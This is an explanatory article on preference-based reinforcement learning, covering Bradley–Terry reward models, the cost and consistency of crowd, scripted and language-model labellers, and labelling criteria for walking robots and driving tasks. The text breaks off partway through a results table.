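# Crowdsourced and programmatic labellers for preference feedback: cost, labelling criteria and consistency

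## How a reward is learned from preference labels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that its later actions earn more. Usually a programmer writes the formula for the reward, but in preference-based reinforcement learning a second model provides it. A labeller records which of two samples of the system's behaviour is better, and the second model learns from many such records to score behaviour in general. When the labellers are people, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

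People had trained software agents with human scores before, but the present form of the method dates from 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. They used comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the move to language models to 2019 and credits the release of ChatGPT with making the method famous.

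### A walking robot and its hand-written reward

*Walker2D*, a standard practice task in the Gymnasium library of simulated environments, illustrates what the comparisons replace. The robot is a flat, two-legged figure with seven body parts and six hinges. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, its controller receives 17 numbers (the height of the torso, the angles of the joints, and various speeds) and sends back six, one torque per hinge. The rule that turns the 17 numbers into six torques is called the **policy**. In practice it is a neural network, and training changes its weights.

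The task comes with a **step-wise reward function**, a hand-written formula that scores every one of those steps:

$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,(a_1^2 + \dots + a_6^2)$$

At each step, the robot gets 1 point for being upright, plus its forward speed $v$ in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort that depends on the torques $a_1$ to $a_6$. A robot moving at 2 metres per second with every torque at 0.5 gets 1 + 2 − 0.0015, or 2.9985, for that step. Somebody had to make several decisions to write even this simple formula. "Upright" means a torso height between 0.8 and 2 metres and a lean of no more than one radian. A robot that stands still gets nearly 1,000 points over the standard episode of 1,000 steps, about a third of what a robot walking at 2 metres per second would get, and whether that is too much is a matter of judgement.

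A **segment** is a short stretch of behaviour, recorded as a sequence of states and actions and shown to human labellers as a video clip. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. At the step length of *Walker2D*, a 1.5-second clip covers nearly 190 steps, so a rater gives one judgement where a reward function would give nearly 190 rewards. They chose the length based on how long raters took to respond. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and the researchers tried to pick the shortest clip for which that held.

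A label can also reflect only what the labeller can see in the clip. Torque is not visible in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from their robot tasks before comparing human labels with the original rewards.

### The training loop

A **preference label** is the record of one comparison: which of two segments is better, or that they are equal. A **reward model** is a learned function, usually a neural network, that scores behaviour in such a way as to reproduce the labels. In the 2017 design three processes run side by side:

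1. The policy controls the robot and generates experience. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward, and the reward model supplies the reward for every step.
2. A sampling program picks pairs of segments from that experience and sends them to the labeller.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the labels collected so far.

The labeller never scores a step, and the policy never receives a label directly. The arrangement saves labour because the reward model, once fitted, can score any number of steps at no further human effort. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for most of their robot tasks, and across their experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. (What that cost in money comes up in the next section.)

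Labelling every pair of segments is impractical because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of segments. A store of 1,000 segments contains 499,500 pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) explains that methods of this kind therefore fix a budget of comparisons for each round.

Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all the labels before training. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no early segment contained, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. In the video game Pong, a policy trained only on early labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. For their main robot experiments, they took a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy moving at random and spread the rest over the training run at a falling rate.

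A drawback of continual refitting is that the reward keeps changing while the policy is learning. The 2017 experiments used reinforcement learning algorithms that can handle this. PEBBLE, a later method that *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used as a baseline, stores old experience for reuse and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes.

### From labels to rewards: the Bradley–Terry model

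The reward model scores single steps, whereas the labels concern whole segments. To connect the two, one adds up. Let $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ be the reward model's score for the step at time $t$, and let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of those scores over a segment $\sigma$. The **Bradley–Terry model**, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort, then gives the probability that a labeller prefers segment 1 to segment 2:

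$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the totals. If the totals are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as segment 1's total increasingly exceeds the other. Chess Elo ratings work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins.

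Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that these predictions match the labels. Write a label as a pair of numbers $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$, with (1, 0) for "segment 1 is better" and (0, 1) for "segment 2 is better". If $p$ is the predicted probability that the labeller prefers segment 1, the cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

$$L = -\left(\mu_1 \log p + \mu_2 \log (1 - p)\right)$$

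and training lowers the sum of this quantity over all the labels. The formula and the loss have barely changed since 2017; *PrefMoE* (2026), for instance, starts from both.

Suppose the reward model currently gives segment 1 a total of 3 and segment 2 a total of 1. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers segment 1 is then $e^3/(e^3 + e^1) \approx 20.09/22.80 \approx 0.881$.

| Labeller's answer | Label | Loss | Effect on the gap of 2 between the totals |
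|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 is better | (1, 0) | 0.127 | widens it, with force 0.119 |
| Segment 2 is better | (0, 1) | 2.127 | narrows it, with force 0.881 |
| Equal | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.127 | narrows it, with force 0.381 |
| Cannot tell | none | none | none |

The "force" is the slope of the loss with respect to the gap, which determines how hard one training step pushes the two totals apart or together. A label that contradicts the reward model here pushes about seven times as hard as one that agrees with it. This is desirable when the reward model is wrong, but the push is just as strong when the label is wrong.

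An "equal" answer enters the data as (0.5, 0.5), while a "cannot tell" answer is left out. The loss for an "equal" answer is smallest when the two totals are the same, although that minimum is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), not zero. Christiano and colleagues found ties useful to the reward model as long as they were not too common. If both clips show the walker lying on the ground, "equal" trains the reward model to treat them as equally bad. If one clip is unintelligible, "equal" would train it to rate the two clips the same when nobody knows whether they are equally good.

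Projects use different numerical codes for these answers, which matters when combining datasets. *PrefMoE* records a single number, with 0.5 for a tie, while *PrefO2O* (2026) uses 1 and 0 for the two preferences and −1 for indifference.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two totals, so totals of 103 and 101 would still give 0.881. The labels therefore don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and researchers set it by convention, for example by shifting the scores to an average of zero. The plain sum also gives every moment of a clip equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the viewer doesn't care whether the robot stumbled at the beginning or at the end.

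A third consequence of the formula, that mistakes almost disappear when the gap is wide, is less realistic. With a gap of 10, the labeller would pick the worse segment about once in 22,000 comparisons, but people press the wrong key more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 and lowers the 0.881 in the example to 0.843.

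Preference labels don't show which steps of a segment made it preferred, so the reward model has to learn this from many comparisons. If labellers consistently prefer segments with a forward-leaning stride and reject those with a backward topple, the simplest way to lower the loss is to score strides high and topples low wherever they occur. With few labels, several different sets of step scores may fit the same labels equally well.

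### Whole answers in place of segments

For a language model, the labeller compares whole answers instead of segments, seeing one prompt and two answers and picking the better answer. The reward model reads the prompt and one complete answer and produces a single number, so there are no steps to add up. Engineers usually build it from a language model by attaching a small output layer that returns a score instead of the next word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes such a model. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends.

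The Bradley–Terry model carries over unchanged. With $r(x, y)$ as the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the loss for one comparison is

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}))}}$$

When an answer with a score of 3 is preferred to an answer with a score of 1, the loss is 0.127, the same as for the robot segments. Many projects ask labellers for finer judgements, such as a rating on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie, and reduced the ratings to a choice between A and B before training.

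The two settings differ in what the labels compare. Robot segments generally begin from different positions, so a labeller may be comparing a well-placed robot with a badly placed one. Two answers to the same prompt have the same starting point, but the labels then contain no comparisons between answers to different prompts. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt therefore does not change the loss, so a score of 3 on one prompt and a score of 2 on another do not show which answer is better.

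Language-model training also begins with a capable model, whereas the robot's policy begins with random movements. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, to preserve the model's existing abilities. Some newer methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization is the best known, still need preference labels but use them to adjust the policy directly, without a separate reward model. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now often train on the result of the check and use preference labels mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

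### Who gives the labels

The loss takes the same form whoever answered. Four kinds of labeller appear in the sections that follow.

**Crowd workers** are people, usually without special expertise, who are paid to compare items according to short written instructions. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) used them in *Uni-RLHF* to build labelled datasets for 30 robot, game and driving tasks.

A **scripted teacher** is a program that adds up the reward in each segment using a known reward function and labels the segment with the higher total as preferred. It needs a reward function that somebody has already written, so it is no use for a new task. Researchers use it in experiments, where they can hide the true reward from the policy, train the policy on the scripted labels, and then measure how much of the true reward it earns. Lee and colleagues built their benchmark on scripted teachers programmed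 to make errors.

A **rule-based teacher** is a program coded from written **labelling criteria**, the rules for what makes one behaviour better than another. It does not use a full reward function. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025), the designer writes pass-fail tests and a few measurements, and a program uses them to judge which of two runs comes closer to passing every test. Scripted and rule-based teachers are both **program-based teachers**.

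A **language-model labeller** is a language model that compares two items according to criteria in its prompt. In the best-known case, Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model reads a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The approach is now also used for robots. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* uses a model that can interpret images to compare scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task, and *PrefCLM* (2024) pools the judgements of several language models as though the models were crowd workers.

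Much of the evidence on how well preference learning works comes from scripted teachers, which are programs with access to the true reward, because their labels are free and instant. Yuan and colleagues object that the benchmarks before theirs relied entirely on such teachers, and that a real crowd is less reliable and consistent.

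## Deciding between preference labels and a hand-written reward

A team training a policy on a new task can either write a step-wise reward function or collect preference labels. Labels are usually cheaper, mainly because people can recognise good behaviour they could not specify. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Anyone who cooks can see which of two attempts is going better, but a reward function would have to define "better" in terms of the robot's sensor readings.

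The *Walker2D* formula sets how many points a metre per second is worth compared with staying upright and saving effort. A labeller who picks the better of two clips makes the same trade-off without putting a number on it, and the reward model estimates the number from many such choices. Comparisons can be more useful than exact scores. In one test, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on the true total reward of each segment instead of on comparisons. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so much in scale. On the Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

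The rest of the saving comes from labelling whole clips and having the reward model score everything that nobody labelled. Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result with single frames. Without a reward model, people would have to watch all the play, which for an Atari game means thousands of hours. They estimated that the reward model cut human interaction by about three orders of magnitude.

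Preference labels are unnecessary when a good measure of the task already exists. If a game has a score, or a sensor detects whether a robot has pressed a button, a line of code can supply the reward.

### What the 2017 experiments cost

Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then asked for comparisons, 700 for a robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36, which is five hours' pay at the US minimum wage. Computing for an Atari run cost about $25, for a day's rental of a machine with one graphics processor. Since computing already cost about as much as labour, they argued, methods that need fewer labels would save little.

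The $36 covers only the time people spent answering, calculated at the minimum wage. It excludes the cost of writing the instructions, recruiting the contractors and checking their work.

To see how much human error mattered, the researchers repeated the experiments with an error-free scripted teacher. On the robot tasks, human labels were at best as efficient as scripted labels and at worst half as efficient. On most Atari games, human labels did as well as or slightly worse than the same number of scripted labels, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. The researchers suggested that the gap might come from labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors labelling the same run, and contractors working in bursts, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of behaviour. These ratios are rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results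 average three or five.

Human labels beat the alternatives in a few cases. The contractors who labelled Ant, a four-legged robot, were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and their labels trained a better policy than the scripted ones did. The original reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car and so rarely earns anything. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and their labels produced a better policy than the game's own score did with a comparable learning algorithm. In Q*bert, however, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

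Tasks with no existing reward function are more informative. The researchers labelled these themselves. They taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg with 800, each in under an hour. They also used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an Enduro agent to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them. They didn't time a programmer writing a reward function for the same tasks, so the results don't show which method is faster.

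### What it costs to write a reward by hand

Programmers usually write reward functions by trial and error. They write a formula, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does and adjust the formula. Each adjustment requires another training run. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and wrote to some of the teams behind them. All eight teams that described how they had designed their rewards had used some form of trial and error.

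For nine of the resulting formulas, Knox and colleagues could work out the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total, although a labeller would have got that comparison right in seconds.

The researchers also calculated how often a car could crash before its average reward fell below that of a parked car. Suppose that a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. The penalty looks severe, but five successful trips make up for one crash, so a car that crashed on one trip in seven would still earn more than a parked one. Even under the strictest of the nine published formulas, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver, by the researchers' estimate, and still come out ahead. (One of the nine was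 for a racing game, to which real-world safety standards don't apply.)

Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to the conditions of the trials. Programmers tend to tune a reward with one learning algorithm and fairly short training runs, then use it for longer runs or with other algorithms, where its effects are unknown. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call this reward overfitting. They cite *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth and colleagues, 2023), in which practitioners struggled to write a good reward with as few as four weights, even for a toy problem where an agent on a small grid has to find food and water.

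A reward is harder to write by hand when it has to cover more situations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes the common problem of a change that corrects a robot's behaviour in one environment but breaks it in another. In one of its studies, 60 online workers set four reward weights for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. The workers were faster, and the final reward was better, when they wrote a separate reward for each environment and a statistical method combined them. Across this study and a simpler one with 30 people, the separate approach took 51% less time on average and cut regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, by 70% in environments the workers had not seen.

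More requirements make the problem harder still, and Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly. Their simulated character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain (lava) 99% of the time, and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. The reward subtracted a penalty at every step that broke a requirement:

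$$R' = R - w_1[\text{not looking}] - w_2[\text{in lava}] - w_3[\text{no energy}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. $R$ is the reward for the main task. If a weight is too low, the policy ignores the requirement, and if it is too high, the policy neglects the goal. Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a policy on every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven policies met it and many also reached the goal efficiently. With two requirements, 2 of 49 policies met both and performed well. With all three, none of the 343 policies did. Each run lasted three million steps, so the last search used about a billion. They acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search method than a grid would have wasted fewer steps, but workable combinations also become rarer for a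 programmer who adjusts weights by hand as requirements are added.

One alternative to preference labels is to let the designer state each requirement as a frequency and have the training algorithm set the reward weights. Each weight rises while the policy breaks the corresponding requirement and falls once the policy meets it. If a program can detect each requirement, as it can detect lava, this method needs no manual weight tuning and no labellers. Preference labels are still better for qualities that no program can easily detect, such as whether a gait looks natural.

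### Language models that write the reward

A person wrote the reward in all of these studies. Language models can now write rewards, which is the best argument against paying for labels.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that automate a programmer's trial and error. In these methods, a language model receives a description of the task and writes several candidate reward functions as code. A training program trains a policy on each candidate, and the language model then uses a report on the results to write revised versions. In one run of Eureka, an early and influential method of this kind, eight first attempts at a reward for pressing a button produced policies with success rates from 0% to 89%.

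The benchmark, released in October 2026, is the work of researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh. They ran six published methods under matched conditions on up to 21 simulated tasks:

- ten in which a robot arm handles objects (Meta-World)
- five standard movement tasks (Gym MuJoCo)
- four in which a robot assists a person, for example with feeding (Assistax)
- two in which a humanoid robot walks or crawls (HumanoidBench)

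Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards without seeing the ones that come with the tasks. Most methods ran five rounds of eight candidates, training 40 policies per search.

A method named REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the results of the others were too close to rank reliably. The researchers also tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward during training
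- summarising the feedback to the language model
- judging candidates by task success
- giving the language model the last four turns of its history

Later rounds of revision helped less, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights in its formulas and rarely changed their structure. A new method, ERA-U, adds five simple choices to RDA, one of the published methods. ERA-U and a close variant, ERA-S, took the top two places in the overall ranking.

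Most published methods pick their best candidate using the benchmark's own reward or success measure, which a new task doesn't have. RDA instead sends frames of each policy's behaviour to a vision-language model (a language model that can also interpret images), which rates how much of the task the robot has completed. ERA-U does the same and still came second overall. A team with neither a reward function nor labellers can therefore get a working reward for many simulated robot tasks from language models alone.

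This takes more computing, because each search trains 40 policies, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained one alongside the reward model. On the humanoid tasks, a search took about 24 hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor. Language models processed about 1.5 million tokens per search across the main experiments. None of the six methods learned from human labels, so the benchmark doesn't show which approach is cheaper overall.

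It does show where automatically written rewards go wrong. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected), both on five-point scales. The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both rescaled from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means the clips rank in the same order on both measures, and 0 means no relation.

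| Tasks | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (movement) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (assisting a person) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The last two correlations are low for opposite reasons. On the humanoid tasks, the problem was the benchmark's reward, which is based on posture and forward speed. Policies obtained it by flailing in ways that the raters did not regard as walking or crawling. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies received more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers hand-wrote two policies that received a comparable reward, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place.

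On the Assistax tasks, the raters were too generous. They gave credit for a plausible pose because the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. Force is just as hard to see in the video. One policy that scored well on the benchmark's reward for scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

This evidence supports using preference labels for some criteria but not others. A labeller would have rejected the hopping humanoid immediately, but might well have preferred a clip in which the arm was hurting the patient. A limit on force is better written as a formula computed directly from the force, while the look of a gait is better left to labels, though these will still be noisy. On the few clips that both raters scored, their scores had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness.

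For the highest-scoring policies, the vision-language model's ratings missed the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. The model was therefore worst at telling a good policy from a very good one, which a search depends on in its later rounds. The human study was small, with only two raters, both of whom helped write the paper. The researchers also used only one language model to write the rewards, so a different model might do better or worse.

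### Using preferences to check a written reward

A team can also combine the two approaches by using a small set of comparisons to test a written reward before training anything on it. For this purpose, Muslimani and colleagues introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in 2025. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, the reward function ranks the same examples by total reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

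$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and $Q$ the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y_0$ the number that only the person ties. The result runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

The driving rewards used earlier (10 for success, 0 for staying parked, −50 for a crash) come from their worked example. They add a fourth option, a car that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on 10%, which earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward function ranks this risky car above the parked one, while most people would do the reverse, and a designer can find this fault without training a policy. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6,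 or about 0.67.

The researchers tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning, who chose the better of two reward functions for the food-and-water problem. When participants saw only the reward functions and 12 ranked examples, they chose correctly 65% of the time, judged by which function trained better policies. When they also saw each function's coefficient, this rose to 93%. They also took about half as long on average, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the timing excluded the work of ranking the examples. The ranking came from the task's own performance measure, used in place of a human expert.

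Because writing a reward is harder than choosing between two rewards, a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips, and the participants saw 15 of the pairs. All participants could see the total reward that their current weights gave to each clip, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

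The participants with the coefficient reported about 30% less mental workload, but they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand remained laborious even with help, and then trained reward models directly on the preferences. Checking a reward against preferences is still useful when a team already has a draft, perhaps from a language model, because a few dozen comparisons cost much less than the hundreds or thousands needed to learn a reward from scratch. The examples have to be varied, because the check can only find faults in the kinds of behaviour they include.

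### Working out a labelling budget

The cost of human labels follows from a few quantities:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{N \times k \times t}{3600} \times w \times (1 + q) + F$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $k$ the number of raters per pair, $t$ the seconds per judgement and $w$ the hourly wage. $q$ is the extra share of paid work for quality control, which covers check questions with known answers, repeated pairs and redone work. $F$ is the fixed cost of writing the instructions, running a pilot and setting up the software. The 2017 estimate corresponds to 5,000 pairs, one rater per pair, 3.6 seconds per judgement and $7.25 an hour, with $q$ and $F$ both zero.

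The number of raters per pair can change the total cost far more than the number of pairs. The table compares 5,000 pairs judged by one person each with 2,000 pairs judged by 50 people each, at the same speed and wage. The 20% for quality control and the $600 of fixed costs (ten hours of an engineer's time at $60 an hour) are assumptions for illustration.

| | 5,000 pairs, 1 rater each | 2,000 pairs, 50 raters each |
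|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours of work | 5 | 100 |
| Wages | $36 | $725 |
| Wages plus quality control | $44 | $870 |
| Total with fixed costs | $644 | $1,470 |

The second design covers fewer than half as many pairs for 20 times the wages. In return, it shows how raters divide on each pair, with a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points. The extra wages are worth paying in a study of disagreement among raters. A team that only wants to train a reward model could instead collect one judgement on each of 100,000 different pairs.

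In the small project, fixed costs make up over 90% of the total, so cheaper labels would save very little. A language-model labeller replaces the wage with a price per call, but somebody still has to write and test the criteria.

The time per judgement varies even more than the number of raters, because long documents take minutes to compare and video clips take seconds. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. For each task, a language model wrote answers at three levels of quality. A lawyer received one answer from each level and either compared them in pairs or scored each one against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Rubric scoring is the closest equivalent to a hand-written reward for text, since an expert has to decide in advance which criteria count and how many points each is worth.

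The median comparison took 1.92 minutes and the median rubric score 4.73 minutes. Yang and colleagues valued most of the lawyers' time at $125 an hour, so a comparison cost about $4 and a set of 5,000 would cost about $20,000. At the $1,000 an hour they assumed for lawyers at large firms, the same set would cost about $160,000. When experts do the labelling, wages far exceed the fixed costs, and a method that needs half as many labels would save about $10,000 at the lower rate or $80,000 at the higher one.

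Comparisons were also more accurate. The answer from the higher quality level won 66.9% of comparisons and got the better rubric score 54.2% of the time (with ties counting as half), while guessing would give 50%. Some of the comparisons' advantage may come from favouring longer answers, because the better answers also tended to be longer. In a follow-up with 300 comparisons, the researchers rewrote the weaker answers to reverse which one was longer, and estimated that about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Relying on length may also partly explain the speed of comparisons. Rubric scores, unlike bare preferences, show which criteria an answer failed.

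The time saved also depends on the number of answers per task. Three answers need three scores or three comparisons, but ten answers need ten scores or 45 comparisons if the lawyers compare every pair. At the median times, comparing every pair is slower than rubric scoring for six or more answers, so a project with many answers per task has to compare only a sample of the pairs to save time.

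## Writing labelling criteria for a crowd

When a crowd labels preferences, the written instructions largely determine what the labels measure. The designer still has to decide how to weigh speed, safety and style against each other, and must write those decisions down in sentences short enough for labellers to remember and exact enough for different labellers to apply in the same way.

### What the criteria have to settle

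Even simple tasks require many decisions about the criteria. Christiano and colleagues, for example, told their contractors as a general rule to pick the clip "in which better things happen", judging only events visible in the clip. A line or two for each robot then explained what "better" meant.

For the two-legged walker, the goal was to move to the right. The instructions specified the joint where the three limbs meet as the point to watch, because otherwise one contractor might follow the leading foot and another the torso. If two walkers did about equally well, contractors were to choose the one with the higher centre. For Ant, the four-legged robot, they were to judge posture first and use speed to break ties.

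Criteria also need a rule for comparing two bad clips. Such pairs are common, since a quarter of the robot comparisons came from an untrained policy moving at random. The instructions for Ant were unclear about this case. According to one sentence, a robot that wasn't upright should at least have its centre as high as possible. According to the next, if neither robot was upright, the faster one was better. Two contractors could follow these instructions and still disagree about a pair of fallen robots.

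Behaviour can also change within a clip. In the Reacher task, a robot arm has to bring its tip close to a target, and contractors were told to prefer an arm that stayed at a middling distance throughout over one that was near for a while and then far away. A reward model that adds up step scores can reproduce this preference only if its penalty grows faster than the distance. For example, if one arm spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2, while another stays at distance 1, the average distance is 1 for both, but the average squared distance is 2 for the first arm and 1 for the second.

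The last decision is when labellers should answer "equal" and when they should abstain. In the pendulum task, two fallen pendulums were a tie, and a pendulum off the side of the screen was usually labelled "can't tell". But if the other clip showed a pendulum still standing, that clip won. For Atari games, contractors treated a clip that began after the player's death as average play, and a clip that showed the death as definitely bad. They also played each game for five minutes before labelling, because it is often hard to tell what a game is about from short clips.

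### One crowd's rules for a walking robot

Yuan and colleagues applied criteria of this kind on a larger scale. They hired about 100 workers aged 18 to 45, from many occupations, none of whom had worked on reinforcement learning or robotics. For each walking dataset, the workers compared 2,000 pairs of four-second clips. The goal was to move as far to the right as possible while using little energy. In paraphrase, the rules for the walker were:

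1. If one robot walks normally and the other is about to fall or walks abnormally (on one leg, say, or slipping), the normal walker wins, even if it covers less ground.
2. If both walk steadily and normally, the one that travels further wins.
3. If both are nearly falling or walking abnormally, the one that keeps a normal standing posture for longer or travels further wins.
4. If these rules don't settle the matter, the worker may answer "equal".

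The first three rules cover pairs in which one robot, both or neither walks normally, so no two of them apply to the same pair. The rules still leave gaps. Rule 3 joins two tests with "or", so it doesn't settle which robot is better when one stays up longer and the other gets further. "Abnormally" has two examples but no threshold. The goal mentions energy but the rules don't, which is probably for the best because nobody can see torque in a video. A person can label clips despite these gaps, but anyone turning the rules into code has to close them.

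Workers could choose left, right or equal, but had no "cannot tell" button. The general instructions allowed "equal" whenever a worker couldn't decide, so the label covers both clips that are equally good and clips the worker couldn't judge.

The labelling rules for driving on a straight three-lane road had an explicit order of priority. A car that reached the endpoint beat one that did not, and a car that left the road or collided lost to one that stayed safe. Next, a car won if its average speed was more than 3 metres per second higher. After that, a car that kept to the target lane beat one that did not. Workers could answer "equal" if the cars spent similar time in the lane and their speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second.

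For comparison, the researchers also wrote an eight-part step-wise reward for driving, which took them several rounds of adjustment. It added points for each bit of distance travelled and subtracted 40 for a collision, so enough progress could make up for a crash, which no amount of speed could do under the workers' rules.

The rules for speed and lane, by contrast, contain a trade-off. A car outside the target lane beats a car inside it only if it is more than 3 metres per second faster, so keeping to the lane is worth exactly 3 metres per second. The designer still had to choose this number, but its unit is one that people can picture. The rules also leave some cases undecided. If both cars keep to the lane and one is 1 metre per second faster, neither car wins, and "equal" isn't allowed. The rules for turning left at a junction avoid this by letting the faster car win whenever safety and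 arrival don't decide the comparison.

### Worked examples and filtering

To help workers apply the rules, the researchers labelled five example pairs for each task and explained their reasoning in detail. They mixed a small number of expert-labelled pairs into the work and discarded labels when accuracy on those pairs fell below a set level. They also read the labels as they came in, noted common problems and improved the task descriptions.

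Yuan and colleagues tested these measures on the left-turn task. Experts labelled 300 stretches of driving, and five crowdsourcing runs each labelled 100 in three settings:

- **Description only:** the workers saw the written task description.
- **With examples:** they also saw the five expert labels and the analysis.
- **With filtering:** the researchers also removed labels that failed the accuracy check.

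Agreement with the experts rose at each step and reached 98% in the third setting. Part of the last increase comes from the method itself, which removed workers who disagreed with the experts. The left turn is also an easy case, because its rules depend on arrival, collisions and speed. The researchers did not run this test on the walking robot, where workers had to decide for themselves what counts as abnormal.

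High agreement shows that the crowd applied the criteria as the experts did, but the policies trained on the labels are better evidence of whether the criteria were good.

### Policies trained on the crowd's labels

The researchers used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy only on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They compared three sources of reward for the same recordings: a hand-written reward function, a reward model trained on scripted labels, and one trained on crowd labels.

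The first three rows below come from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for simulated robots, in which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. These rows show results for IQL, the most consistent of three learning algorithms, with the simplest reward network.

| Tasks | Measure | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
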